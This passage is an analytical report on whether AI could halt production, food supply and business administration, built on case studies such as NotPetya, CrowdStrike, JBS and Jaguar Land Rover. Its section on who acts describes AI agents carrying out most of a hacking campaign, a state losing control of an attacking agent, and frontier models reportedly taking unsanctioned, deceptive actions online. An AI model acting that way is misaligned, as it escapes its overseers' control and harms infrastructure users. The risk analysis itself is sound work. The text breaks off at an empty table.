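# AI-driven disruption of factories, farms and offices as a catastrophic risk

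## The scenario and the terms it needs

AI-driven disruption of factories, farms and offices is a threat scenario in which artificial intelligence systems stop or sabotage production, food distribution and business administration in many places at once, for long enough to cause shortages and severe economic loss. People may direct the systems, or the systems may act without anyone's control. No such event has happened. Hackers have halted operations at single companies and attacked groups of power plants on a single day, and in at least one campaign an AI system did most of the intruders' work. The main dispute is over how much can be learned from these smaller events about the larger one.

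Insurers routinely write detailed scenarios for disasters that have never occurred. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on estimating catastrophic harm from AI, describes a US government programme that asks insurers what they would lose if a car bomb scattered radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The scenario specifies the street corner and the wind. The paper divides possible catastrophes into events nobody has imagined, events people have imagined but not seen, and events already on record. An estimate based only on the record leaves out the first two kinds. Writing a scenario in detail also restrains alarm, because it makes implausible steps easier to spot.

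### The chain of links

Written out in that way, the scenario has five links:

1. An attacker, human or AI, gains access to many systems.
2. Those systems fail at about the same time.
3. Their owners cannot restore them quickly.
4. The buffers run out. A buffer is any stock, spare capacity or manual method that keeps supply going while the normal system is down.
5. Households and businesses go short, or so many firms lose their income that the wider economy contracts sharply.

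Each link needs its own evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this point about longer chains that end in human extinction, where each arrow "requires a separate empirical or theoretical argument". If each of the five links had a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about 3% of the time. Those odds are invented, and real links can strengthen one another. For example, an attacker who destroys the backups along with the working systems also makes the third link more likely.

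In a 2025 attack in Poland, the chain broke partway. CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, reports in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) that attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large heat and power plant on 29 December, in freezing weather. The attackers had access and coordination. The grid operator lost its remote link to the wind and solar farms, but they kept generating. At the heat plant, which serves almost half a million customers, security software blocked the destructive program. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) added a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attackers stopped a steam turbine there, but the chain failed at the third link because operators restored the turbine before any customer lost heat. The attackers' infrastructure largely matched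 that of a known hacking group, so the case is evidence about simultaneous sabotage but little evidence about AI.

Experienced people disagree about the second and third links. In Axios' *The Big One*, a set of interviews from February 2026, Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, expected a major attack to hit a few targets or one industry, since it "makes no sense to burn the resources of the ultimate offense on everything". Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, worried that AI would help attackers disable backup systems too, preventing a timely recovery. Because Mandia's argument is about what a calculating attacker would choose, it is a good argument against a deliberate worldwide strike by a state but a weaker one against an accident. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) reports that many scholars regard the effects of cyberattacks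 so far as small and reversible, at least in military terms; the financial damage has been substantial.

How bad the fifth link must be depends partly on the definition of "catastrophic", which can mean anything from about a billion dollars of damage to the permanent collapse of civilisation.

### Who, or what, is acting

AI can contribute to the disruption as a tool that people use, as AI agents that people launch and that then act alone, or as agents outside anyone's control. An AI agent is an AI model that plans a series of actions and carries them out with software tools, with little or no human direction between steps.

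When people use AI as a tool, the attackers are the familiar ones. Lohn lists states, criminals, terrorists, politically motivated hackers, thrill seekers and insiders. A criminal might ask a model to help write a malicious program and then plant it himself. He chooses the target and the timing, and AI changes only how quickly and how well he works. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that measuring this change requires comparing him with a similar person who has no AI.

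A gang with ten skilled members can attack only so many victims at once. AI agents that act alone after launch loosen that limit, which bears directly on access and simultaneity. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic assessed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against roughly thirty targets around the world. According to Just Security, the group automated 80 to 90% of the operation. People still started the campaign and did the rest.

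Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can readily stop them. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that some definitions require only a loss of reliable direction or oversight, while others require no clear path to regaining control; some cover failures of present systems and others only those of superhuman ones. Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, treat sustained loss of control over rogue cyber agents as a possibility that policy should address. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) makes the stronger claim that fully autonomous cyberweapons offer a credible path to catastrophe, and that both military ethicists and people who warn about AI have paid them too little attention.

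Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, described to Axios how an agent might pass from one category to another. In his scenario, a state uses an agent to break into systems that supply food or water, then loses control of it, and the agent causes an outage the state never ordered. Nakasone also said that governments hesitate to attack the United States because it would retaliate. That threat may deter a government from ordering an outage, but it has no effect on an agent the government no longer controls.

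Evidence for uncontrolled agents is thinner than for the other two categories. In August 2026 the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spoke of recent incidents in which leading AI models took unsanctioned actions on the open internet, some of them deceptive. His agency discussed no individual cases, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour*. Unsanctioned actions would be the first step in such a chain of events, but many more would have to follow before a factory stopped.

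### Offices, plants and the controllers between them

Office systems are the ordinary business computers and software that handle orders, payroll, stock, invoices and messages, such as the program a clerk uses to enter a shop's order for forty crates of beer.

Operational technology is the computers and networks that run physical processes. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as technology that interacts with the physical world by monitoring or changing devices, processes and events. An everyday example is a supermarket's refrigeration system, with its temperature sensors, compressors, defrosting equipment and alarms.

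An industrial controller is a small computer that switches or regulates a machine according to a stored program. In a shop freezer, the controller repeatedly compares a sensor's temperature reading with the setting and turns the compressor on or off. If an attacker changes the setting, the machine will carry out the wrong instruction, as happened in shops in several European countries during attacks on such controllers in October and November 2026.

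Office computers and operational technology also age and recover differently. According to NIST, typical office equipment lasts three to five years, while operational technology lasts ten to fifteen or more. A restart often fixes a fault in an office computer, but restarting a continuous industrial process usually affects production, so engineers must plan shutdowns for software updates days or weeks ahead. Old weaknesses therefore stay in place for a long time. However, NIST advises designers to let a plant fall back in stages, from full automation to closer human involvement to entirely manual operation. Where staff still know how to run the plant by hand, this fallback can limit the disruption.

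A cyberattack can stop a factory without touching its machines, as happened at the Japanese brewer Asahi. At about seven in the morning on 29 September 2025, Asahi's systems failed, and four hours later the company cut its network connections and isolated its data centre. Asahi Group Holdings' *Investigation Results and Future Measures on Cyberattack Data Exposure* (2025) describes ransomware, malicious software that locks data until the victim pays, on servers and some office computers. The company's first public notice listed only orders, shipments and call centres as suspended, but the breweries stopped too. "Production is not directly affected", a spokesperson said in Asian Trader's *Cyberattack halts shipments from Asahi*. Production had stopped because the company could not ship its products.

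A working bottling line still needs instructions on what to fill and somewhere to put the bottles. Without orders, the warehouse staff do not know which crates to load onto which lorry, so finished goods pile up until there is no more room and the line has to stop.

Asahi's staff handled some orders manually, and The Star's *Asahi ships orders manually after cyberattack* (2025) cites a Japanese broadcaster's report that they used paper and fax machines. Tokyo shops still had the beer that first Friday, but restaurants, bars and stores later ran low. *Japan's Asahi Aims to Restore Logistics by February Following Cyberattack* (Bridge, 2025) reports that six factories resumed production in the week after the attack, but that the company expected normal logistics only by February. October sales at its three main domestic businesses were 10 to 40% below the previous year's. The harm began in an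 office, reached the plants and lasted for months, but it was limited to one company, and competitors could keep brewing.

### Failing together and failing in turn

In a common-mode failure, many systems fail together because they share a component, a supplier or a weakness. For example, if ten bakeries use the same ordering program, a faulty update could stop all of them on the same morning. A cascade is a failure that spreads because one system depends on another, as when a flour mill breaks down and the bakeries it supplies run out of flour and close two days later. A coordinated attack is a set of separate attacks that somebody has timed to coincide, and the targets may be otherwise unconnected. Burglars could, for example, agree to break into all ten bakeries on the same night.

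Infrastructure researchers use similar categories. *Modelling interdependencies between the electricity and information infrastructures* (2008) distinguishes common-cause failures from cascading ones and adds escalating failures, in which one breakdown makes a separate one worse or slower to repair. For example, a telephone outage during a blackout slows repairs because crews cannot reach each other.

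NIST gives an example of a cascading failure. A communications network fails, and the operators of a power grid can no longer monitor or control part of it. A large generator goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance spreads until whole regions are blacked out and water treatment, refineries and pipelines stop. A real cascade occurred in Texas in February 2021, when a winter storm disrupted natural gas production. *Resilience to High Consequence Cascading Failures of Critical Infrastructure Networks* recounts how the failure spread to gas-fired power stations, then to the wider electricity system, the water supply and the petrochemical industry.

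Two failures on the same day form a cascade only if the second system would have kept working had the first not failed. The attacks in Poland clearly do not meet this test. The attackers used the same destructive program against the manufacturer and the large heat plant, but neither depended on the other, and CERT Polska judged the manufacturer an opportunistic target unrelated to the rest. As Sienicki and Sienicki write, "correlation alone does not demonstrate a cascade". Simultaneous failures can still start a cascade. A shared flaw may stop a hundred mills at once, and the bakeries that depend on them will then stop too.

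Estimating the damage requires knowing which mechanism is at work. A shared flaw directly damages only the sites that have it, so the estimate depends on how many sites use the product and how quickly each can be back in service. A cascade can reach sites the attacker never touched and keep growing after the attack ends, so the estimate depends on which sites supply which others and how much stock they can use if deliveries stop. Using products from different suppliers protects against a shared flaw, but it does little against a cascade, such as when ten bakeries depend on the same mill for flour.

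### How long stocks last

In this example with invented numbers, a country loses 30% of its daily supply of some food. Substitutes replace a third of the loss, which leaves a shortfall of 20% of normal daily supply. Shops and warehouses hold enough stock for four days of normal use. To cover the shortfall, the country draws a fifth of a day's use from those stocks each day, so they last 4 ÷ 0.20 = 20 days.

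In general, with *S* for the stock in days of normal use, *f* for the share of supply that stops and *r* for the part of that share which substitutes replace:

days until stocks run out = *S* ÷ (*f* × (1 − *r*))

The table keeps *r* at one third and varies the other two.

| Share of supply that stops | Net daily loss | Stock of 2 days | Stock of 4 days | Stock of 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10% | 20 days | 40 days | 100 days |
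| 30% | 20% | 10 days | 20 days | 50 days |
| 60% | 40% | 5 days | 10 days | 25 days |

Duration matters as much as scale because the drain on stocks is the net daily loss multiplied by the number of days. Suppose a country has four days of stock. If 60% of supply stops for one week and the net loss is 40% of normal daily use, the total loss is 2.8 days of use, which the stock covers. If only 15% stops and the net loss is 10%, but the repair takes ten weeks, the total loss is seven days of use. The stock then runs out on day 40, and the country is 10% short for the remaining thirty days.

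The formula holds only if people shop as usual and can get to the stock. If buyers panic and purchase a quarter more than normal, the daily drain in the original example rises from 20% to 45%, and the four days of stock last just under nine days instead of twenty. Beer in a warehouse doesn't help while the computers that release it are down. On day 21 of the original example, the stock is gone but 80% of normal supply still arrives, and whether anyone goes hungry depends on who gets it.

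## Office computers failing together: NotPetya in 2017 and CrowdStrike in 2024

Twice in seven years, office computers in many countries failed within hours of each other. In June 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine into the networks of multinational companies. In July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. AI played no part in either event, but both show how widely office systems can fail at once and how long repairs take.

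### NotPetya

*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) traces the outbreak to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian firms used for tax reports. Hackers planted a hidden entrance in the program and used it to release NotPetya on 27 June 2017. Many multinationals had M.E.Doc at their Ukrainian subsidiaries. From there NotPetya spread by itself through the parent company's network, partly by reusing passwords it found on infected machines. Microsoft had already issued a relevant security fix, but one computer without the fix could expose others that had it. Many firms put off such updates because they feared disrupting their other software.

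NotPetya looked like ransomware. It scrambled the index a computer needs to find its files, then displayed a demand for payment. But the attackers had not kept track of the codes that would unlock the machines, so paying was useless. They wanted to paralyse Ukrainian banks, firms and government offices, and the malware also spread to the multinationals.

The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, which took ten days. Its volume fell by only 20%, because staff handled the rest manually. At its terminals in New York and New Jersey, the computers, phones and gate system went down, and workers turned to paper. The drug company Merck had to stop manufacturing, research and sales, and could not supply some vaccines to the US public health agency. Merck put the cost at about $670 million in 2017. The food company Mondelez lost the use of its worldwide logistics systems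 and recorded $180 million of damage, including $84 million spent on investigating and restoring its networks.

NotPetya stopped work for three to four weeks at many of the companies it hit directly. Customers of TNT Express, FedEx's European delivery business, still had late parcels and invoices six weeks after the attack.

The usual estimate of NotPetya's total damage, about $10 billion, comes from a White House assessment. Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to President Trump, confirmed the figure to the journalist Andy Greenberg for a 2018 article in *Wired*, which does not explain how it was calculated. Crosignani and colleagues could document $1.8 billion in costs, reported by eight listed companies. Their list leaves out private firms, hospitals, government agencies and every company in Ukraine, the country NotPetya hit hardest. The true total is therefore well above $1.8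 billion, but nobody outside the White House can check whether it reaches $10 billion.

### Losses among customers and suppliers

The same economists also measured how far the damage spread. They illustrate their method with two similar American makers of medical equipment, one that ships with Maersk and one that ships with a line that escaped the attack. If the first firm's profits fall relative to the second's after June 2017, the attack is the likely reason. They made this comparison for 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the companies the attack hit.

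The customers' yearly operating profit fell by 1.3% of their assets relative to similar firms, about a quarter of what a typical firm in the sample earned. The total comes to $7.3 billion, four times the direct losses, but it is much less certain than the direction of the effect. The standard error implies a 95% range of under $1 billion to about $14 billion. An MLex news report on the study gave $15 billion, double the figure in the 2021 revision.

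Customers with at least five suppliers in the affected company's industry had no measurable loss, while those with one to four lost 2.9% of assets. The customers drew on their bank credit and maintained both employment and investment. Their own customers had no measurable loss, so as far as the data can show, the damage spread no further. The economists also found no significant effect on the affected companies' suppliers, who could deliver later or sell to someone else. Suppliers to Jaguar Land Rover fared worse in 2025, when a cyberattack stopped the carmaker's factories for weeks.

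These results are reassuring about a shock of NotPetya's size, but they depend on conditions that a larger attack could remove. In 2017, rival suppliers were still working, the economy was growing, and banks had money to lend. If an attack stopped most companies in an industry, a customer with five suppliers might find all five closed.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike's software watches for intruders from deep inside Windows, and the company frequently sends it new descriptions of what an attack looks like. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates contained a mistake. As Khaleej Times' *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (2026) explains, the new content called for 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. Trying to read the missing input caused a memory error. Such an error would have closed an ordinary program, but this deep in the system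 it crashed the whole computer.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed by then, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Many crashed again at every restart, before they could download the correction. Somebody had to start each of these machines in a restricted repair mode and delete the faulty file. If the disk was encrypted, they first needed to find its recovery key. A company with a small IT department and hundreds of branches could therefore need days to repair its machines, even if it knew what was wrong. Ten days after the crash, CrowdStrike said about 99% of its Windows installations were back online.

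The failure grounded flights, knocked out some financial companies and news outlets, and disrupted hospitals, small businesses and government offices, according to Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026). Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated that the failure cost it $500 million.

There is no good figure for the worldwide loss from the CrowdStrike outage. Parametrix, a company that insures businesses against cloud outages, estimated $5.4 billion in direct losses for the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. That estimate omits smaller firms, public bodies and nearly everything outside the United States. The risk-modelling company CyberCube estimated insured losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion, which excludes the losses of any hospital or shop without cyber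 insurance.

### The two events compared

| | NotPetya | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Deliberate attack | Mistake by a supplier |
| Speed | Spread between machines within hours | Reached all affected machines within 78 minutes |
| Machines | No reliable worldwide count; 49,000 PCs and servers at Maersk | About 8.5 million |
| State of the data | Scrambled, with no working key | Intact |
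| Recovery | Ten days to reinstall Maersk's systems; three to four weeks' stoppage at many firms | Hours to days for most machines; about 99% back within ten days |
| Lasting effects | Some customers dropped the stricken suppliers the following year | Large financial losses, but little permanent loss of data |

NotPetya was more destructive than CrowdStrike's update but less widespread. A worldwide stoppage would require a failure that was both destructive and widespread. If the 2024 update had erased disks, the owners of 8.5 million machines would have needed working backups, and many would have been competing for the same outside specialists. Maersk's ten-day recovery from NotPetya would then be a poor guide to how long repairs would take, since Maersk is rich and could hire help.

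### The outages of November 2026

A third failure on this scale came on 12 November 2026, when Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, went down worldwide for almost 24 hours. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the cause was a hidden defect in the gateway servers, which receive users' requests and pass them on. The defect emerged when maintenance had taken some servers out of use, traffic from the meetings program Teams had moved onto the gateway, and use in North America was at its peak. Microsoft would normally have coped with all three conditions together.

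As servers froze, automatic systems sent their traffic to the ones still running, which then froze too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in North America stopped responding, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the repair, restart it again and return it to use. Early attempts failed because waiting traffic swamped the restored machines, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*.

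Hospitals in Britain cancelled some operations and went back to paper records. International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Anderson Economic Group of about $7 billion in losses. The ratings company Morningstar DBRS estimated insured losses at $300 million to $500 million. Microsoft found no business messages permanently lost and ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools.

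Centralisation had made the failure widespread, but it also helped with the repair. Microsoft's engineers could fix servers in large blocks, sometimes more than half a region at a time, and every customer benefited. In 2024 the broken machines were in thousands of separate offices, and each owner had to send somebody to fix them.

On 13 November the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the country after instability spread to 17 of its 22 regional control centres. Bryan Bedford, the agency's head, told Congress that a technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, had forced through the installation of a router without knowing that the line he was connecting had a fault. A flood of messages then overwhelmed the network. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* describes this as a preliminary finding and also reports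 that the contractor, L3Harris, blames an incompatibility between two types of router. L3Harris said it had asked the router's manufacturer, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, for a software change. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) reports that the manufacturer said it had received no such request, and that the transport secretary called for an independent investigation on 2 December. It is well established that the work in Arkansas set off the flood, but the reason the equipment reacted as it did is still in dispute.

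Less is known about the failures that followed. On 16 November JPMorgan Chase processed some payments late, which also delayed transfers for customers of other banks. UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026) attributes the delay to a software error, while CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) attributes it to a hardware fault in a data centre. Chase denied that a cyberattack caused the delay. United Airlines had a fault in its check-in system the same day and gave few details.

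Posts on social media had predicted a worldwide cyberattack for 17 November, and many people thought the run of failures was the start of it. No evidence connects the failures. Large outages are also now common enough that some can happen close together by chance. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cites a tracker run by the company Control Plane, which counted 18 major outages at four big cloud companies between January and 10 November 2026. The tracker has counted 62 since January 2020, so the average for 2020 to 2025 was about seven a year. Some of the increase may come from better record-keeping.

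### How far a shared supplier can spread a failure

Offices depend on a small number of cloud companies. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took a little over 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* reports that Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, had an outage of more than eight hours in October 2025, a week after a more disruptive one at Amazon. A year later a power fault at a single Google data centre in London disrupted card payments at the online bank Revolut across Europe.

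AI companies share some of these dependencies. International Business Times' *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that when Microsoft's email failed in November 2026, the tools that let OpenAI's and Anthropic's models read users' Microsoft mail and calendars failed too. An office that planned to use an AI assistant as its backup for handling email would have lost both.

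Cloud companies divide their services into regions that can fail separately, so high market share alone does not establish that someone who broke into one of these suppliers could stop the world's offices. In March 2026 drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *閉鎖、停電、紛争* (Belson, 2026) describes several days of increased connection failures in Amazon's two regions there, with no worldwide collapse. Microsoft had similar barriers between groups of servers, but they failed in November.

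Different barriers limited NotPetya. It got in through Ukrainian tax software, which a company with no business in Ukraine had no reason to install. The advertising group WPP was infected but lost only about $15 million because its systems were not fully integrated. The attack was also hard to repeat, because its makers worked for a state's military intelligence service and used code from the US National Security Agency that another group had leaked two months earlier. AI agents that can break into companies may make the skills for such an attack less scarce.

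CrowdStrike limited the damage from its faulty 2024 update partly by withdrawing the file and helping customers recover. An attacker controlling the same update system would have done neither, but would first have had to break into a security company and stay hidden there. More than 99% of Windows computers also kept working, and many offices could borrow capacity from unaffected colleagues or competitors.

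CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such updates in stages, so that a bad one should crash a small group of machines before it reaches the rest. This works well against faults that appear immediately. But Microsoft's defect also went out gradually, over several weeks from July 2026, and caused no visible trouble for more than three months, by which time it was on gateway servers all over the world. A saboteur who could build in a similar delay would also get past a staged release.

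## Stopped factories and meat plants: JBS in 2021 and Jaguar Land Rover in 2025

Most attacks on producers hit one company at a time, and two of the largest are well-documented examples of how a stoppage spreads. In 2021 a ransomware attack closed American beef plants belonging to JBS, the world's largest meat company, for about two days. In 2025 an attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) stopped its factories for more than five weeks, and thousands of smaller firms lost their orders. Public accounts attribute both attacks to human criminals and mention no use of AI.

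### JBS

The first closures were outside the United States. Transport Topics' *Meat Plant Shutdowns Spreading After Cyberattack on JBS* reported that by 31 May 2021 JBS had cancelled all its beef and lamb slaughter in Australia and halted a large plant in Canada. That plant, in Brooks, Alberta, has more than a quarter of Canada's beef capacity (Fortune, 2021). American plants were closed for a holiday that Monday, so the effect there appeared on Tuesday.

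Accounts differ on how many of JBS's American plants closed. Union officials said all nine of its beef plants had, according to Western Ag Network's *JBS Shutters U.S. Plants in Response to Cyber Attacks* (2021). Pork Business' *U.S. Cattle Slaughter Drops 27,000 Head* cites a Bloomberg report that the five largest had stopped and others had slowed down. National figures are consistent with a nearly complete stoppage at JBS. The company had about 23% of the country's slaughter capacity, and American plants slaughtered 94,000 cattle that Tuesday, 22% fewer than a week earlier.

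The plants recovered quickly. On Tuesday night, JBS expected most of them to be working the next day (Neeley, 2021, *JBS Plants Reopening After Cyberattack*). National slaughter was 13% below the previous week's level on Wednesday and back to normal on Thursday (Mitchell, *JBS Cyber Attack and Cattle Slaughter Update*). On Saturday it was 26% above the level of two weeks earlier, probably because the plants were catching up.

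JBS paid the attackers $11 million in bitcoin, according to D'Agostino (2022). The company announced the payment on 9 June and said most of its plants were already running when it paid, so the ransom does not explain the fast restart.

Wholesale prices for the better grade of boxed beef rose by about 1% on Tuesday, and those for a cheaper grade by almost 2%, according to Manitoba Co-operator's *U.S. livestock*. But cattle futures, which are contracts for later delivery of animals, fell. Buyers expected less beef, while farmers had animals ready for slaughter and nowhere to send them.

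The missing production was too small to cause a national shortage. The shortfalls of 22% on Tuesday and 13% on Wednesday add up to about a third of one normal day's slaughter. Chilled beef in sealed packaging keeps for weeks, so shops were still selling meat from animals slaughtered well before the attack. Cattle can also stay on a feedlot for a few extra days, at the farmer's expense. These buffers would have helped much less in a stoppage of several weeks. In 2020, Covid-19 outbreaks closed meat plants for longer and did disrupt supplies.

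### Jaguar Land Rover

JLR's factories stopped because the company switched off its own computers. JLR (2025) announced on 2 September 2025 that it had suffered a cyber incident and had responded first by shutting down all its systems worldwide. According to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *JLR Cyberattack*, the company could not isolate single plants or functions, so production scheduling, parts ordering and sales all went down together. JLR has released few technical details, so it is unclear whether the intruders reached any operational technology, although the restart in October suggests that they did little damage there.

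JLR restarted its operations in the order in which a car is built. On 8 October staff began returning to the engine and battery plants, the presses that stamp body panels, and the body and paint shops. JLR (2025) planned to resume car assembly in Slovakia and at Solihull in the English Midlands later that week, and at Halewood on Merseyside after that. Transport Topics' *Cyberattack Drives Major Loss at Jaguar Land Rover* puts the halt at almost six weeks, slightly longer than the company's dates imply. Production was back to normal by mid-November, according to JLR (2026).

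JLR employs 34,000 people in Britain, and its British suppliers employ about 120,000 more, according to the UK government's *Government backs Jaguar Land Rover with £1.5 billion loan guarantee*. These suppliers had not been hacked, but their orders stopped while they still had to pay wages and rent. A factory that makes Range Rover sunroofs cannot easily sell them to anyone else. A parliamentary committee heard that some small suppliers could run out of money within a week, according to S&P Global's *UK government mulls financial aid for Jaguar Land Rover suppliers*. One supplier dismissed 40 people, almost half its staff.

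Suppliers remained short of cash after orders resumed. JLR normally pays suppliers 60 days after they send an invoice, so in September they were still waiting for payment for parts delivered in the summer. JLR's automated payment system was also down, so its staff had to settle those invoices manually. A supplier that delivered nothing in September could expect no payment in November, and one that resumed deliveries in mid-October would normally not be paid until mid-December. Firms further down the chain had to wait until their own customers could pay them.

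JLR introduced a £500 million scheme that paid qualifying suppliers most of an order's value soon after it was placed, up to 120 days earlier than usual, starting with those most critical to restarting production. In December Johnathan Dudley, an accountant at Crowe UK, warned that the two-week Christmas closure could put smaller firms out of business while they were still waiting for money to reach them through the supply chain, according to Greater Birmingham Chambers of Commerce's *Christmas crunch time for JLR supply chain* (2025).

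The government had announced its own support on 28 September. It guaranteed most of a commercial loan of up to £1.5 billion, which JLR could repay over five years, and left the banks with £300 million of the risk. The guarantee went to JLR rather than its suppliers because checking each supplier would have taken too long and many of the smaller ones might have failed the credit test, according to a letter from Peter Kyle, the business secretary, summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State relating to the loan guarantee* (2025). Global Trade Review's *Jaguar Land Rover cover went beyond UK Export Finance risk limits* reports that even this single guarantee exceeded the risk limits of UK Export Finance, the agency that provided it, and needed explicit government approval.

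JLR had still not drawn the loan at the end of March 2026, according to JLR (2026), so none of the guaranteed money had reached suppliers. The company had arranged a separate £2 billion facility with banks a few days before the government's announcement. The guarantee may still have reassured lenders and suppliers that JLR would survive.

### How much the JLR stoppage cost

The best-known estimate of the loss from the 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) is £1.9 billion, from the Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British non-profit that rates the severity of cyber incidents. The centre gave a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion and estimated that the attack affected more than 5,000 British organisations. More than half of the loss fell on JLR and most of the rest on its suppliers. The estimate excludes JLR's overseas operations and its foreign suppliers and dealers.

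The centre's model starts from JLR's lost output. During the halt, JLR's British plants made almost 5,000 fewer vehicles a week, which the centre valued at £108 million a week in lost profit and continuing fixed costs. It assumed that production would rise in a straight line from 8 October to its normal level in early January 2026, then run at 120% of that level for three months. It estimated suppliers' losses from the same production path and added the cost of investigating the attack and rebuilding JLR's computers.

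The estimate depends heavily on the recovery date. At £108 million a week, five weeks without production cost £540 million. A factory recovering steadily from zero loses half its normal output on average, so a recovery lasting until early January adds roughly £690 million. JLR was back to normal by mid-November, which reduces that addition to about £290 million. On this account alone, the model's figure for JLR may be £400 million too high, and its figure for suppliers may also be too high. However, the centre assumed that JLR would keep its key suppliers solvent, and any failures among them would raise the loss.

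JLR's accounts give firmer figures for part of the cost. The company recorded £196 million of cyber-related costs in the quarter to September and another £64 million in the next quarter. Its annual profit before tax and exceptional items fell from £2.5 billion to £14 million, but American tariffs, weak sales in China and the end of older Jaguar models also contributed.

Vehicle output fell sharply, but the British economy as a whole barely changed. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, first estimated that vehicle output fell by 28.6% in September, which took 0.17 percentage points off GDP growth and left the economy 0.1% smaller than in August. It later revised these figures to a 29.5% fall in vehicle output and 0.1% growth in the economy. Vehicle output then rose by 9.6% in October and 25.5% in November, to about 97% of its August level.

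Car buyers had alternatives. Britain registered more new cars in September 2025 than in any September since 2020, even though Jaguar Land Rover, one of the country's largest carmakers, was making none.

### Food shops and distributors in 2025

Attacks on food retailers and distributors in the same year disrupted the systems used to direct deliveries, although the food itself was undamaged. Ordering systems at the British retailer Marks and Spencer went down in April and store managers could not refill their shelves, according to Computer Weekly's *One year on from the M&S cyber attack*. Its online store closed for nearly seven weeks. The Co-op, another British grocer, shut down some of its systems and ran short of goods in some shops. Co-op News' *UK retail co-ops face up to the rising cyber-crime threat* reports that other cooperative retailers that buy through the same group were also seriously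 disrupted.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre put the combined cost of the Marks and Spencer and Co-op attacks at £270 million to £440 million, according to Rowe's *Jaguar Land Rover cyber loss put at £2 billion*. The Co-op's revenue for 2025 was only 2.3% lower than the year before, but the attack cost it £107 million in profit, according to Professional Security's *Cyber loss comments*. Most Co-op customers could shop elsewhere for a few weeks.

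United Natural Foods, a wholesaler that supplies Whole Foods and thousands of other North American grocery shops, took its systems offline in June 2025 after it found intruders. Its staff kept some deliveries going manually, but shelves in some shops emptied, and the main ordering systems took about three weeks to return. The company estimated its lost sales at $350 million to $400 million, roughly a fifth of the $1.8 billion or so it normally sells in three weeks. Asahi's switch to paper and fax later that year also saved most of its sales.

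Manual work therefore kept a good deal of food and drink moving. But a clerk with a telephone can arrange only the most urgent deliveries, and cannot replace a system that matches thousands of products to thousands of shops every night.

### Production made up and production lost

A stoppage costs less if the company can do the same work later. JBS still had the cattle, customers who wanted the beef, and some spare hours on Saturday, so it could make up most of its lost production within about a week.

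There is little sign that JLR made up its lost cars. JLR (2026) reported that deliveries to dealers from January to March 2026, its first full quarter of normal production, were still 14.5% below those of a year earlier. The planned end of older Jaguar models explains some of that gap and could hide some catching up. Even so, buyers who chose another make in September are unlikely to buy a JLR car as well in the spring.

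Other losses can never be made up. A restaurant cannot serve last week's dinners, and a farmer who misses the harvest may have to wait a year. The FBI warned in 2022 that criminals were timing attacks on farms for planting and harvest, when victims are more likely to pay. Animals also have to be fed on time. In 2021 hackers demanded $5.9 million from New Cooperative, an Iowa grain business whose network manages the feeding schedules of millions of chickens, pigs and cows.

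A temporary stoppage can also become permanent if a supplier runs out of cash. Suppose a small firm makes a bracket for JLR, spends £50,000 a week on wages and rent, and has £200,000 in the bank. With no income, it fails after four weeks, even if it would have five weeks of orders to fill once JLR restarts. JLR then has to find another firm to make the bracket, which slows its own recovery. Researchers at the University of Salford point out that smaller firms further down the supply chain are the most exposed, since they may have fewer customers and less money to fall back on.

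### If ten firms stopped together

The agriculture researcher Asaf Tzachor told D'Agostino in 2022 that food companies had recorded about 50 malware and ransomware attacks in two years, none of them catastrophic. Those attacks came at different times, so most of each victim's competitors were still operating. If ten competitors stopped in the same week, they could not cover for each other.

In an invented example, ten equal mills supply all of a country's flour, and each can raise its output by a tenth in an emergency. Shops and warehouses hold four days of normal supply.

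| Mills stopped | Supply lost | Replaced by the other mills | Net shortfall | Days until stocks run out |
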